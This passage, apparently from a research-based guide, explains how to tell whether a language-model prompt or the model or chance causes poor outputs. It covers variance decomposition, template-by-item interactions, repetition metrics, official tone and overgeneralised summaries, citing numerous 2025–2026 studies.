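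These results are less impressive than they look because the threshold for a false result was low. In the diary task, a model had to pick the second day in 53% of 100 comparisons. A fair coin gives at least 53 heads in 100 tosses about 31% of the time, so if the set-up had no effect on either model, a lucky result would still fail to recur about 69% of the time. Thomas and colleagues chose this threshold to detect small shifts. Only two of the diary results reached 59%, which they give as the threshold for statistical significance. The experiment is good evidence that a retest removes lucky results, but weaker evidence about prompts that strongly push models towards one answer.

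A shop needs to know how a prompt behaves on the model it already uses, so checking fresh outputs from that model is a more relevant test than waiting for a new one.

### Checking against human labels

Rules, logs and retests make selection visible and remove luck, but only a comparison with human labels can show whether the model's labels are correct. Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using a small human-labelled sample. The simplest was to analyse only the human labels. Another used human labels where they existed and the model's labels everywhere else. Others used the texts with both kinds of label to estimate the model's errors and correct the final result for them.

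| Method | False positives | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Human and model labels mixed, with no correction | 30–38% | Little better than model labels alone |
| 100 human labels only | About 10% | A small sample misses many real effects |
| 100 human labels plus model labels, corrected by Confidence-Driven Inference | About 5% | Misses many more real effects than the uncorrected mix |

Confidence-Driven Inference concentrates human labelling on texts where the model seems likely to be wrong, then adjusts the calculation for that uneven selection. It reduced false positives to the rate expected at a 5% threshold. But corrections of this kind raised the rate of missed or reversed effects by up to 60 percentage points, so a researcher who uses one may be exchanging false discoveries for missed ones. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the combined risk of error fell to about 20%, lower on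 average than for any method that used a model.

Choosing the model or prompt more carefully helped much less. Picking the model that agreed best with the human sample lowered the risk by about four percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o. In some tasks, using the best prompt instead of an average one gained five points or more, but this optimistically assumes that the researcher had enough human labels to identify it. These gains are modest if the aim of screening prompts is to make the conclusions reliable.

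Human labels protect against errors only if there are enough of them and the labelers are careful. Desai and colleagues found comparisons based on tiny samples, including one that used 50 posts from a collection of 68,000. If a category makes up 2% of the posts, a sample of 50 will contain about one example of it. For eight of the 50 tasks, the papers reported no check.

For text generation, the nearest equivalent is to have someone other than the prompt's author mark fresh outputs without knowing which prompt produced them. This prevents the marker from favouring one prompt, but the marker may still share the author's mistakes. In the tram example, a second council employee would catch the error only by looking up the opening year.

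## How much variation comes from the prompt, the model and chance

Discarding a prompt because of a bad output makes sense only if the prompt caused it. The model might write badly whatever the wording, or the output might be a chance result that a second run would not repeat. To tell these cases apart, researchers run several models on several prompts, many times each, and calculate how much of the variation is associated with the model, how much with the prompt and how much with neither. Statisticians call this variance decomposition.

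### Splitting the variation into parts

Suppose two models each write two paragraphs about the tram line for each prompt, and someone scores each paragraph from 0 to 10 for how much it sounds like a press release. The scores in this example are invented.

| | "Describe" | "Present" | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 and 4 | 4 and 6 | 4 |
| Model B | 2 and 4 | 8 and 10 | 6 |
| Prompt's average | 3 | 7 | 5 |

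The overall average is 5, and four things move a score away from it.

- The model moves it by 1 point, since A averages 4 and B averages 6.
- The prompt moves it by 2 points, since "Describe" averages 3 and "Present" averages 7.
- The interaction moves it by 1 point. Model and prompt together predict 5 + 1 + 2 = 8 for B with "Present", but B's scores there average 9, because "Present" affects B more than A. The other three combinations also miss their predicted average by 1.
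- Chance moves it by 1 point, the distance between each score and the average for its combination.

The variance of the eight scores is their average squared distance from the mean of 5, which is 7. The squares of the four figures, 1, 4, 1 and 1, also add up to 7. The prompt therefore accounts for 4/7 of the variance, or 57%, and the model, the interaction and chance account for 14% each.

For run r of model m with prompt p, the general formula is

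Yₘₚᵣ = μ + αₘ + βₚ + (αβ)ₘₚ + εₘₚᵣ

where μ is the overall average, α the effect of the model, β the effect of the prompt, αβ their interaction and ε chance. A mixed-effects model uses this formula but treats the tested models and prompts as samples from larger populations, and estimates how much the effects vary there. For a table as small as this one it would give quite different shares, because two prompts are poor evidence about prompts in general.

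The mixed-effects model also corrects an error in the hand calculation. An average of n runs still contains 1/n of the chance variance, and *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) points out that a simple decomposition treats such averages as exact. It therefore counts some of the chance variance as part of the other components: half of it with two runs per combination, but only 1% with 100 runs.

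Leaving out the interaction causes a different error, because its variance then counts as chance. In the table, the share for chance would rise from 14% to 29%. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) fits a formula without interactions and warns against calling the remainder pure noise. If each model runs each prompt only once, nobody can separate the interaction from chance.

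### Twelve models, ten prompts and a hundred runs

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this kind on open-ended writing. In December 2025, the team asked 12 models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for creative uses of a plastic bottle. Each model answered ten prompts 100 times each at its default settings, for a total of 12,000 answers. Software scored the originality of each idea from 1 to 5 and averaged the scores within each answer. The team also counted the ideas in each answer.

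Five of the ten prompts were deliberate strategies that would be expected to change the answers, such as "You are the most creative person on the planet" or an instruction to avoid generic ideas. The others were a plain baseline and four minor changes: a rewording, a new order, typing errors, and a ban on titles and colons. Haase and colleagues report the average and standard deviation for every combination of model and prompt, so the shares can be recalculated by hand without the five strategies, as in the third column of the table. The same calculation for all ten prompts comes within 1.5 percentage points of the published shares.

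| Source of variance | Originality, all ten prompts | Originality, baseline and four minor changes | Number of ideas, all ten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.43% | about 9% | 4.22% |
| Model | 40.94% | about 67% | 51.25% |
| Interaction | 12.07% | about 5% | about 11% |
| Chance | 10.56% | about 19% | 33.70% |

Most of the 36% therefore comes from the deliberate strategies. Even 9% probably overstates the effect of neutral changes, because the reworded and reordered prompts both added a request for "inventive" ideas. Those two prompts raised average originality by 0.14 and 0.10 points. Typing errors and the ban on colons changed it by about 0.02 at most.

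These shares also depend on which models were included. GPT 5.2 gave 158 ideas on average and Mistral Nemo gave 11, a difference so large that almost any effect of wording looks small beside it. For a team that has already chosen its model, the relevant shares are those that leave out differences between models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, the ten prompts account for about 70% of the variance in the number of ideas. It averaged 15 ideas with the creative persona and 76 when told to think step by step. For originality, the baseline and minor changes account for about 42% of the variance within a typical model, and chance accounts for the other 58%.

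For a user with only one model, one disappointing answer is therefore weak evidence that the prompt is bad. Haase and colleagues suggest running the same prompt again before rewriting it. Chance may matter even more for a single product description, because a score for one text varies more than an originality score averaged over dozens of ideas.

Although the interaction share is small, some prompts clearly affect models differently. Banning titles and colons raised GPT 5.2's originality by 0.15 points and lowered Gemini 3 Pro's by 0.21, shifts that nearly cancel out when averaged. With 100 runs per combination, neither is plausibly due to chance. Someone who tested the ban only on Gemini 3 Pro could have rejected a prompt that helped GPT 5.2.

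Repetition, a common reason to reject a prompt, varied widely between models. Gemma 3 27B repeated particular phrases in 64% of its outputs, while 99.5% of GPT 5.1's ideas were unique. The prompt mattered too, since the ban on titles and colons lowered the share of unique ideas by 5.9 percentage points. But Gemma 3 27B's repetition comes mostly from the model, so replacing prompts would not address its main cause.

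The experiment covers one task and one object, and the scoring software tends to give longer ideas higher marks. The exact percentages are unlikely to carry over to other kinds of writing.

### Why reported shares differ so much

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three models judged whether 141 answers from other models were safe, using several wordings of the instructions. Wording alone accounted for under 0.5% of the variance, the choice of judge for 43.8%, and the interaction between judge and wording for 12.4%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, everything related to the prompt accounted for 2.7% of the variance, and accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3% across four wordings.

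Romanou and colleagues appear to contradict this. They attribute about half of the variance in most open models to changes in the prompt, and more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The figure is over half on MMLU.

The shares differ mostly because they are shares of different quantities. Romanou and colleagues divide up the variance of individual answers, each either right or wrong, so every answer that flips counts. Messing divides up the variance of the average score, in which flips in opposite directions cancel. Romanou and colleagues' figure, which they describe as an upper bound, also includes the effect of typing errors and, because they ran each prompt only once, some chance variation.

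Messing's MMLU test originally had a fifth wording, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Many responses to it ran on until the software cut them off. Messing excluded this prompt because it did not ask for the same form of answer as the others. Scoring the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share of variation from 2.7% to 70%.

This is good evidence for a limited kind of screening. One broken prompt can cause most of the variation in a set, so it is worth finding. But once it is removed, the remaining four prompts differ by less than two points of accuracy, and their ranking in a small trial would mostly be due to chance.

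### Telling a model's values from noise

Researchers who study the values of language models have a similar problem, because an answer that seems to express a model's outlook may come from the wording of the question or from chance. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) examines studies that place models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which arranges countries by their answers to values surveys. One axis runs from survival to self-expression values, and the other from traditional to secular values.

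Nguyen and Ahmad asked 12 models ten survey questions, such as how justifiable abortion is on a scale from 1 to 10. Each of their 30 system prompts paired one of ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being" or "a world citizen", with one of three tones. Neutral prompts only introduced the question. Friendly prompts added phrases like "We'd love to hear your genuine perspective", and combative prompts demanded a direct, candid answer.

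For each model and question, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Each σ is a standard deviation. σ_seed measures the spread over ten runs of one prompt, σ_prompt the spread over the 30 prompts, and σ_culture the spread between the average answers of different models. For GPT-4o and the abortion question, σ_seed is 1.03, σ_prompt is 0.98 and σ_culture is 1.46, so the ratio is (1.03 + 0.98) / 1.46 = 1.38. A ratio above 1 means that the combined noise from seeds and prompts is larger than the differences between models that a researcher wants to interpret.

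The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 model-question pairs (42%). The median was 0.87 and the highest was 5.56. Three other pairs had no ratio because the models refused to answer so often.

Nguyen and Ahmad add the two kinds of noise to get a deliberately cautious upper bound. Independent sources of noise combine through their squares, which for GPT-4o on abortion gives √(1.03² + 0.98²) = 1.42, slightly less than the spread between models. Applying the same formula to the published figures for every pair leaves fewer than 40 with a ratio above 1. The spread from the 30 prompts alone is larger than the spread between models in only about one pair in eight. This is still a serious problem for anyone who reads a model's position off the map, but the 42% does not measure how much wording matters.

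The noise estimates have different weaknesses for different models. For the open models, the team measured chance at temperature 1 but tested the 30 prompts at temperature 0, where chance has little effect. The ratio therefore combines noise from two temperatures that no user would have at once.

The paper estimates chance variation in commercial models from ten runs of one neutral prompt, because running all 30 prompts ten times would have cost too much. OpenAI lets users set a seed, a number that controls the random draws, but Anthropic does not. The paper therefore records zero chance variation for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on every question. This zero results from the set-up and does not show that the model's answers are stable, so Nguyen and Ahmad treat Claude's ratios as lower bounds.

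Chance can also be mistaken for an effect of wording. GPT-4o answered each of the 30 prompts once, at a temperature that allows random variation, so its σ_prompt includes chance as well as any effect of wording. On abortion, its answers to the 30 prompts were no more spread out than its answers to one prompt repeated ten times (0.98 against 1.03). These figures are not evidence that wording affected GPT-4o's answer to that question.

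The effect of tone is harder to dismiss because, on average, both the friendly and the combative tone moved models towards self-expression and secular values. The largest shift, for Mistral-7B, was 2.41 map units, comparable to the distance between some countries. Qwen2.5-3B moved by only 0.11. Nguyen and Ahmad say researchers should fix the prompt in advance so that they are not free to choose its tone later. But a demand for candour is a cue that might also change a person's answers. Mistral-7B also gave no usable answer to a question about God under 12 of the 30 prompts, so missing answers may explain part of its shift.

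That question also shows how rewording a prompt to suit one model can make it less reliable. AceGPT-7B had refused the original survey wording, so the team first asked about "the role of God" instead. The reworded question was the least reliable of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45. Restoring the original wording lowered the ratio to 0.95.

### Prompts that fail on some items and not on others

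The effect of a prompt template can also depend on the item that fills its blank. One template might produce good descriptions of kettles and poor ones of coats, while another does the reverse. In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (University of Potsdam), Sadrieh (2026) measured how common this is in four open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using 11 collections of questions, each with 5 to 15 templates written by people.

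Sadrieh compares two gaps. The global gap is the difference between the average scores of the best and the worst template. The local gap takes the best and the worst template separately for each question, and then averages the differences. The interaction fraction is

ρ = 1 − global gap / local gap

If one template is best on every question and another is worst on every question, the two gaps are equal and ρ is 0. If all templates have the same average but succeed on different questions, the global gap is 0 and ρ is 1.

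The average was 54%, ranging from 41% for Qwen3-8B to 66% for Qwen3-0.6B. It exceeded 70% on two kinds of task: judging whether one sentence follows from another, and judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The models used greedy decoding, so sampling variation did not contribute. Few templates did badly on most questions. The exception was HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage, where the average was 15% and a few templates did badly on nearly every question. Screening whole prompts is meant to catch templates like these.

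The 54% does not mean that rejecting a prompt is usually pointless. Suppose template A gives a good text for 70% of products and template B for 50%, and each succeeds or fails independently of the other.

| | B good | B bad |
|---|---|---|
| A good | 35% | 35% |
| A bad | 15% | 15% |

The global gap is 20 points. The templates differ on half of the products, so the local gap is 50 points and ρ is 1 − 20/50 = 60%, higher than Sadrieh's average. Even so, a shop with 10,000 products gets 2,000 more good texts from A than from B. If it drops B, it loses good texts for the 1,500 products where only B works.

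Sadrieh's results also suggest that the choice of template can still matter. The gap between the best and worst templates' average scores was still 34% to 57% of a model's average score. Adding templates can alone raise the interaction fraction, because each question is then more likely to have at least one success and one failure.

Given this finding, one poor description of a coat is a reason to delete that description and perhaps to try another template for coats. It is a reason to drop the template altogether only if the template also does worse than the others across a varied set of products. All the templates should be tested on the same products, because otherwise one that happened to get products that are harder to describe will look worse than it is.

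The shop could keep two templates and generate a text from each for every product, which would recover most of what it would lose by using either template alone. In the example, at least one text is good for 85% of products. But the shop has to pay for twice as many texts and find a reliable way to choose between them. Assigning templates by type of product is cheaper, but it works only if the failures follow a pattern. The interaction fraction doesn't show whether they do, because it doesn't distinguish a template that produces bad texts for coats from one that fails on scattered products for no visible reason.

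### Training models to be less sensitive

If no single template is best, another solution is to train the model so that the choice matters less, usually by including several phrasings of each training task. Sadrieh did this with 48 collections of tasks and then tested the models on kinds of task left out of training.

During training, each phrasing produces a gradient, which gives the direction and amount of change in each parameter that would reduce the model's error. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters using the average of these gradients. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the gradients for at least two phrasings pointed in opposite directions on 57% of the parameters, and averaging cancelled about a fifth of the gradients' size.

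The phrasings agreed far more than chance would produce. A typical training collection had about five phrasings, and five random directions would include a conflict 94% of the time, compared with the 57% observed. The phrasings' overall similarity also suggests agreement. It averaged 0.54 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

Sadrieh adapted two methods from work on merging separately trained models. Prompt-TIES works in three steps:

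1. For each phrasing, set the smallest fifth of the gradient values to zero.
2. For each parameter, add up the remaining values and choose the sign, plus or minus, of the total.
3. Average only the values with that sign, and ignore the rest.

Suppose four phrasings give +0.6, +0.4, −0.3 and −0.05 for one parameter. The ordinary average is about +0.16. Prompt-TIES might drop the −0.05 as too small. The other three add up to +0.7, so it keeps only the positive values, +0.6 and +0.4, and averages them to get +0.5. This changes the parameter about three times as much as the ordinary average would, and the −0.3 has no effect on the result. Prompt-DARE differs only in the first step, where it drops a random fifth of the values and enlarges the others to compensate.

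The table shows results for the two small models, in which Sadrieh trained every parameter. The score, out of 100, measures how closely an answer's words match those of the reference answer. The variance measures how much a question's score changes across templates. It includes only questions the model could answer under at least one template.

| Training | Llama 3.2 1B, score | Llama 3.2 1B, variance | Qwen3 0.6B, score | Qwen3 0.6B, variance |
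|---|---|---|---|---|
| One phrasing per task | 48.1 | 0.149 | 52.1 | 0.133 |
| Several phrasings, shuffled | 52.2 | 0.114 | 54.8 | 0.124 |
| All phrasings of an example together, averaged | 50.4 | 0.119 | 54.7 | 0.111 |
| The same, with Prompt-TIES | 50.0 | 0.067 | 54.1 | 0.056 |
| The same, with Prompt-DARE | 48.1 | 0.063 | 54.0 | 0.056 |

Merging roughly halved the variance. If answers were simply right or wrong, a fall from 0.119 to 0.067 would be like going from one template in seven disagreeing with the rest to one in fourteen. The loss of accuracy was small compared with ordinary averaging, but Llama scored 2.2 points lower with Prompt-TIES than with shuffled phrasings, and 4.1 points lower with Prompt-DARE. The methods also need more memory, because they keep a separate gradient for every phrasing.

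A model can become more consistent and still do worse on some questions. Sadrieh looked at six questions on which the shuffled Llama model had been especially inconsistent across seven templates. With Prompt-TIES, the number of correct answers rose from 20 to 29 out of 42, and the model gave the same answer under every template for four of the questions. One of those four answers was wrong. Asked what happened after a couple got engaged, the model replied that they took some time apart. The shuffled model had given the right answer, that they planned a wedding, under three of the seven templates. Part of the overall improvement is to be expected, because questions chosen for extreme inconsistency in one model will usually be less inconsistent in another.

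The size of the gain depends on how the answers are scored. When Sadrieh compared the probabilities of the possible answers instead of reading what the model wrote, Prompt-TIES lowered the variance by about 11% for Llama and 2% for Qwen. Sadrieh reasonably argues that this kind of scoring hides sensitivity that matters in use, but the result also suggests that the models' underlying preferences between the answers became only slightly steadier. Even after merging with Prompt-TIES, Llama's best and worst templates were still 29 points apart.

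The advantage faded in the two 8-billion-parameter models, for which Sadrieh trained a small set of added parameters to save computation. Prompt-TIES lowered the variance for Llama 3.1 from 0.034 to 0.026, but a rival method that penalises differences between the output probabilities lowered it to 0.022. Prompt-TIES made no useful difference for Qwen3. Both models were much steadier than the small ones, whatever the training method. Someone who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't use any of these methods, and Sadrieh did not test them on models of that size.

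Liu and Chu argue that models fail to group equivalent prompts together in their hidden states. In another experiment, Sadrieh trained the two small models to group them, and the hidden states of equivalent prompts moved much closer to one another than to those of other prompts. But the variance across templates stayed the same or rose slightly, and Qwen's score fell by 4.4 points. Bringing equivalent prompts closer together was therefore not enough to remove the effect of wording.

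## What repetition, official tone and false claims reveal about a prompt

Repetition, official tone and false claims differ in how often the prompt causes them and in how much harm it does to drop a good prompt by mistake.

### Measuring repetition

A text can repeat itself, or it can be nearly the same as other texts from the same prompt. For repetition within a text, researchers count n-grams, which are runs of n neighbouring words:

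repeated share = 1 − (number of different n-grams / number of all n-grams)

"The tram is fast. The tram is quiet. The tram is clean." contains 11 pairs of neighbouring words, but only seven different ones, so the repeated share is 1 − 7/11, or 36%. Long texts reuse common pairs such as "of the", so a fair comparison requires texts of similar length. The measure also misses repetition across texts. If three separate runs each produce "The tram is fast.", each text has a repeated share of 0%, even though all three are identical.

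For sameness across texts, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, use the probability that two items drawn at random are the same. If each different item appears c times among N items in all, the probability is

collision probability = sum of c(c − 1) / N(N − 1)

Suppose that five of ten product descriptions open with "Elevate", three with "Discover", one with "Meet" and one with "Enjoy". The chance that two descriptions picked at random share an opening word is (5 × 4 + 3 × 2) / (10 × 9), or 29%. If the shop bans "Elevate" and those five descriptions open with "Upgrade" instead, the chance is still 29%. Counting only the banned word would wrongly suggest that the repetition had gone away.

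The same thing happened with names in fiction. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages. With ordinary prompts, two characters had the same name 7.3% of the time on average. When given a list of overused names to avoid, the models repeated other names instead. The share of names found in civil registries also fell by more than half, so the models were inventing names in place of the banned ones.

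Their own method worked much better:

1. The model writes a story with placeholders for the names.
2. It proposes five sets of names and states a probability for each.
3. Software gives each name a score, s, for how often it has appeared in the model's ordinary stories or in the current batch, whichever is higher.
4. The software picks a set at random, with weights that favour a high stated probability, p, and a low total score. Each weight is p × e^(−λs), where λ sets how heavily repetition counts.

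If one set has a stated probability of 0.6 and a total score of 0.20, and another has 0.4 and 0.01, then with λ at 10 the second, fresher set is chosen about 82% of the time. The method lowered the collision probability to 0.4%. The placeholders and the request for several candidates alone cut collisions by 89%, and having the software track earlier names brought the reduction to 95%.

Ideas are harder to count than names, so researchers compare whole texts by converting each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. They then calculate the cosine similarity of two lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common.

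### Similar answers from different models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to 25 models, using 100 open-ended requests based on real users' messages. They collected 50 answers per request from each model, at settings that allow substantial random variation. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. Some identical phrases still appeared when the team paraphrased the request, so a shop that rejected a prompt because it produced "Elevate your" might well see the phrase again with a reworded prompt.

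Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on what it is compared with. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore re-examined pairs of answers collected by Jiang and colleagues that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs already had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. Among all pairs of answers to the same request, Jiang and colleagues had found 61% above 0.8, even with a decoding method designed to increase variety. That share is higher, but some difference is inevitable because the full set includes pairs that express the same idea.

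Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers cluster. When they asked 15 more recent models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. However, time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity. Testing whether models repeat themselves more than people do would require human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect some, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and did not use the results.

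A human comparison does exist for stories. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models for a story using five wordings, including "Write a story" and "Please tell a story", and collected 1,000 stories per model and wording. Of the 20,000 stories, 51% mention a lighthouse and 26% a character called Elias. At least one of 11 words, some as ordinary as "baker", appears in 88%. "Elias" is about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of recent novels, and amateur stories posted in response to prompts on Reddit resemble the novels. Changing "Write a story" to "Tell me a story" would probably not get rid of the lighthouses.

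Hamilton and Mimno looked for the source in the public training data of one of the four models, OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. The 11 words are rare in the general text on which developers first train the model. They appear in under 4% of the stories used in post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, but the share of stories containing them rises from 3% in the first of those stages to 11% in the last. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which leaves lighthouse keepers as a safe choice, but they have not tested this explanation.

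### When the prompt reduces variety

Chat services wrap a user's message in markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's answer should begin. These markers are part of the prompt, although users neither type nor see them. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five small open models the same instructions with and without the markers. Across nine tasks, the bare instruction produced more varied output in 41 of 45 comparisons. With Llama-3-8B, removing the markers doubled the average distance between ten continuations of the same short story, measured as 1 minus their cosine similarity, from 0.19 to 0.38. The team also asked for random news 1,024 times. With the markers, most of the headlines were about science, while the bare instruction also produced headlines about sport, health and politics.

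Plain labels such as "user" and "assistant" also reduced variety, though less than the full set of markers. The markers especially narrowed the model's choice of early tokens, which fits the idea that a text's direction often depends on a few early choices. Some of the variety gained by removing the markers may be undesirable, because a chat model may answer less well without its usual format. Users of commercial chat services can't remove the markers.

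Changing the role that users assign to the model does not reliably add variety. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, reports that without a role, the model gave the same answer on every run to ten of 193 questions. With a role, the number of such questions ranged from six for a Latin American respondent to 17 for a liberal one.

Asking for one text at a time also causes repetition. In *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle email, a model that rewrote requests one by one kept reusing a stock opening. The researchers then asked for six versions in each call, gave each a different framing, and chose the valid one whose opening words had appeared least often so far.

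### Asking for several answers at once

The request for several versions adapts a technique that Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Verbalized Sampling*. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each. The theory behind it blames the people who rate answers during post-training. If they prefer familiar text, training will reward a model for producing the most familiar of several equally good answers. Among those answers, the new probabilities are proportional to

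(old probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Here α measures the raters' preference for familiar text, and β measures how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Suppose three equally good jokes start with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With γ at 3, these become 78%, 17% and 5%, even if nobody thinks the first joke is better.

To check that α is positive, the team took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked equally correct. The raters tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful, which gave estimates for α of 0.57 and 0.65. Predictable text may also be clearer or better organised, so some of this preference could be for quality rather than familiarity.

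The table shows variety on a scale where 0 means that all the answers have the same embedding. The averages cover several models.

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list of five | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Asking for a plain list produces about 60% to 90% of the gain, so also asking for probabilities adds less than the list itself. Human readers' ratings mostly matched this for jokes. For stories, readers saw almost no improvement from a plain list (2.76 on a four-point scale, against 2.74 for single answers) but a clearer one when the prompt also asked for probabilities (3.06). *Verbalized Sampling* reports that both kinds of request lowered writing quality somewhat, though less in larger models.

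Later tests support the general approach more than the request for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that the technique does about as well as, or slightly worse than, a prompt that asks for all the answers in a list. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities with the list prompt and 87% when the same prompt also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model covered 92% and 94%. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) reports that stories shrank to single sentences when the prompt didn't request a length. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) combines the technique with restoring some of the model's layers from before post-training, and gets more variety than from the prompt alone. This suggests that a better prompt recovers only part of what post-training removed.

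Simple rewording also has some effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five variations on their request for a metaphor, including one that assigned the role of a poet known for startling imagery. All five increased the measured variety of the texts, but even the strongest variation did not clearly add ideas. It reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a model could assign to a single idea. However, the share of answers that the model could not assign rose from 20% to around 40%, and the estimated number of distinct ideas grew only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance.

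Variety is not always desirable. In *Beyond One Output* (2026), people who develop prompts for a living or for research said that creative tasks benefit from varied output but factual ones need consistency. A shop may want every kettle description to end with the same safety warning, in which case that repetition is no reason to reject the prompt. One participant in the study had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts hundreds of times by hand, because a single output could easily mislead her.

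### Scoring official tone

Official tone is harder to score. One option is a readability formula such as the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

Applied to three invented texts, it gives mixed results.

| Text | Grade | Sounds official? |
|---|---|---|
| The new tram opened in May. It runs every ten minutes. | 1.6 | No |
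| The commencement of tram services represents a significant milestone for the municipality. | 15.6 | Yes |
| We are proud to announce our new tram. | 0.8 | Yes |

The formula detects long words and sentences, so it flags the second text but not the third, which sounds like a press release because an institution is speaking about itself. A usable score would also have to include such features, for example by counting announcements, unattributed praise and uses of an institutional "we".

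Readability scores can still reveal that a model's register is wrong for the setting. In one experiment in *Verbalized Sampling*, models played someone being asked to donate to a charity. Real people's replies had an average reading grade level of about 3.6. Asking the models for several candidate replies made the dialogue more varied, but their replies remained harder to read than the human ones. A prompt that reduces repetition may therefore leave the register too stiff.

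Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, provide three further markers. They designed them to detect overly broad conclusions, but the markers also describe much of what makes a text sound authoritative:

- It makes a claim about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective", without saying how many people it applies to.
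- It reports a past result in the present tense.
- It turns a finding into a recommendation.

In one of their examples of the second marker, the original abstract reports that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats of a certain kind. ChatGPT's summary says that coffee "does not significantly increase" them, which makes the result of one study sound like settled medical knowledge. In another example, the abstract said that its findings had implications for government communicators. Claude 2 turned this into advice that they "should consider using more formal communication designs".

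Tone can give a text unearned authority by removing the signs that help readers judge how much evidence supports a claim. An institutional voice also implies that somebody checked the text and will answer for it. *Verbalized Sampling* cites psychological research in which people judged text as more truthful when it was easy to process, so a short, friendly paragraph in plain language can also win more trust than it deserves.

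A cue in the prompt, such as the role of press officer or an official document given as an example, can produce this tone. Training can also contribute. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that raters prefer confident, widely applicable answers to careful ones, and that models learn to leave out qualifications. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, removing "press officer" from a prompt will not remove all of the tone.

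An authoritative tone is right for some genres, such as clinical guidelines, which have to make recommendations. A screener who rejects every authoritative text may end up with casual ones that make the same unsupported claims.

### Official tone and a government's position

Sounding official is different from repeating a government's position. "The audit committee found that the tram line had exceeded its budget" is formal and critical of the council. "Honestly, everyone loves the new tram" is casual and could have come from the council's campaign. Screening for tone would miss text like the covert propaganda in Goldstein and colleagues' survey experiment, which promoted claims that suited Russia or Iran without presenting itself as an official statement.

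To detect a government's position, a reader has to score what the text claims and leaves out, ideally without being influenced by its style. The language of the prompt matters too. If state media produced much of the text in a language, a model might lean towards that state's account when a user writes in that language. Translating a question would then change the answer. Research on values makes such an effect plausible. Reviewing earlier work, Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026) note in *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* that the language of a prompt can shift a model's responses and how well they match users' values. But a shift in values could reflect the culture of the language's speakers. To attribute it to a government, researchers would have to compare the answers with positions that the government has taken and that many speakers of the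 language do not share.

### Counting false claims

A false claim is a statement that a reliable reference contradicts. The error rate depends on whether the scorer counts false claims or texts that contain them. If 2% of claims are false and the errors are independent, a description with five claims has a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with 20 claims has a 33% chance. Screening prompts by the share of texts with errors therefore tends to favor prompts that produce vague descriptions, even if detailed descriptions are just as accurate per claim.

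Many statements mislead without being plainly false. Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the scientific abstracts and articles they summarised. They called a conclusion generalised if it had at least one of the three markers above. One prompt only asked for a summary, one told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and one told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows the percentage of summaries of 100 medical abstracts that contained a generalised conclusion, compared with 20% of the abstracts themselves.

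| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
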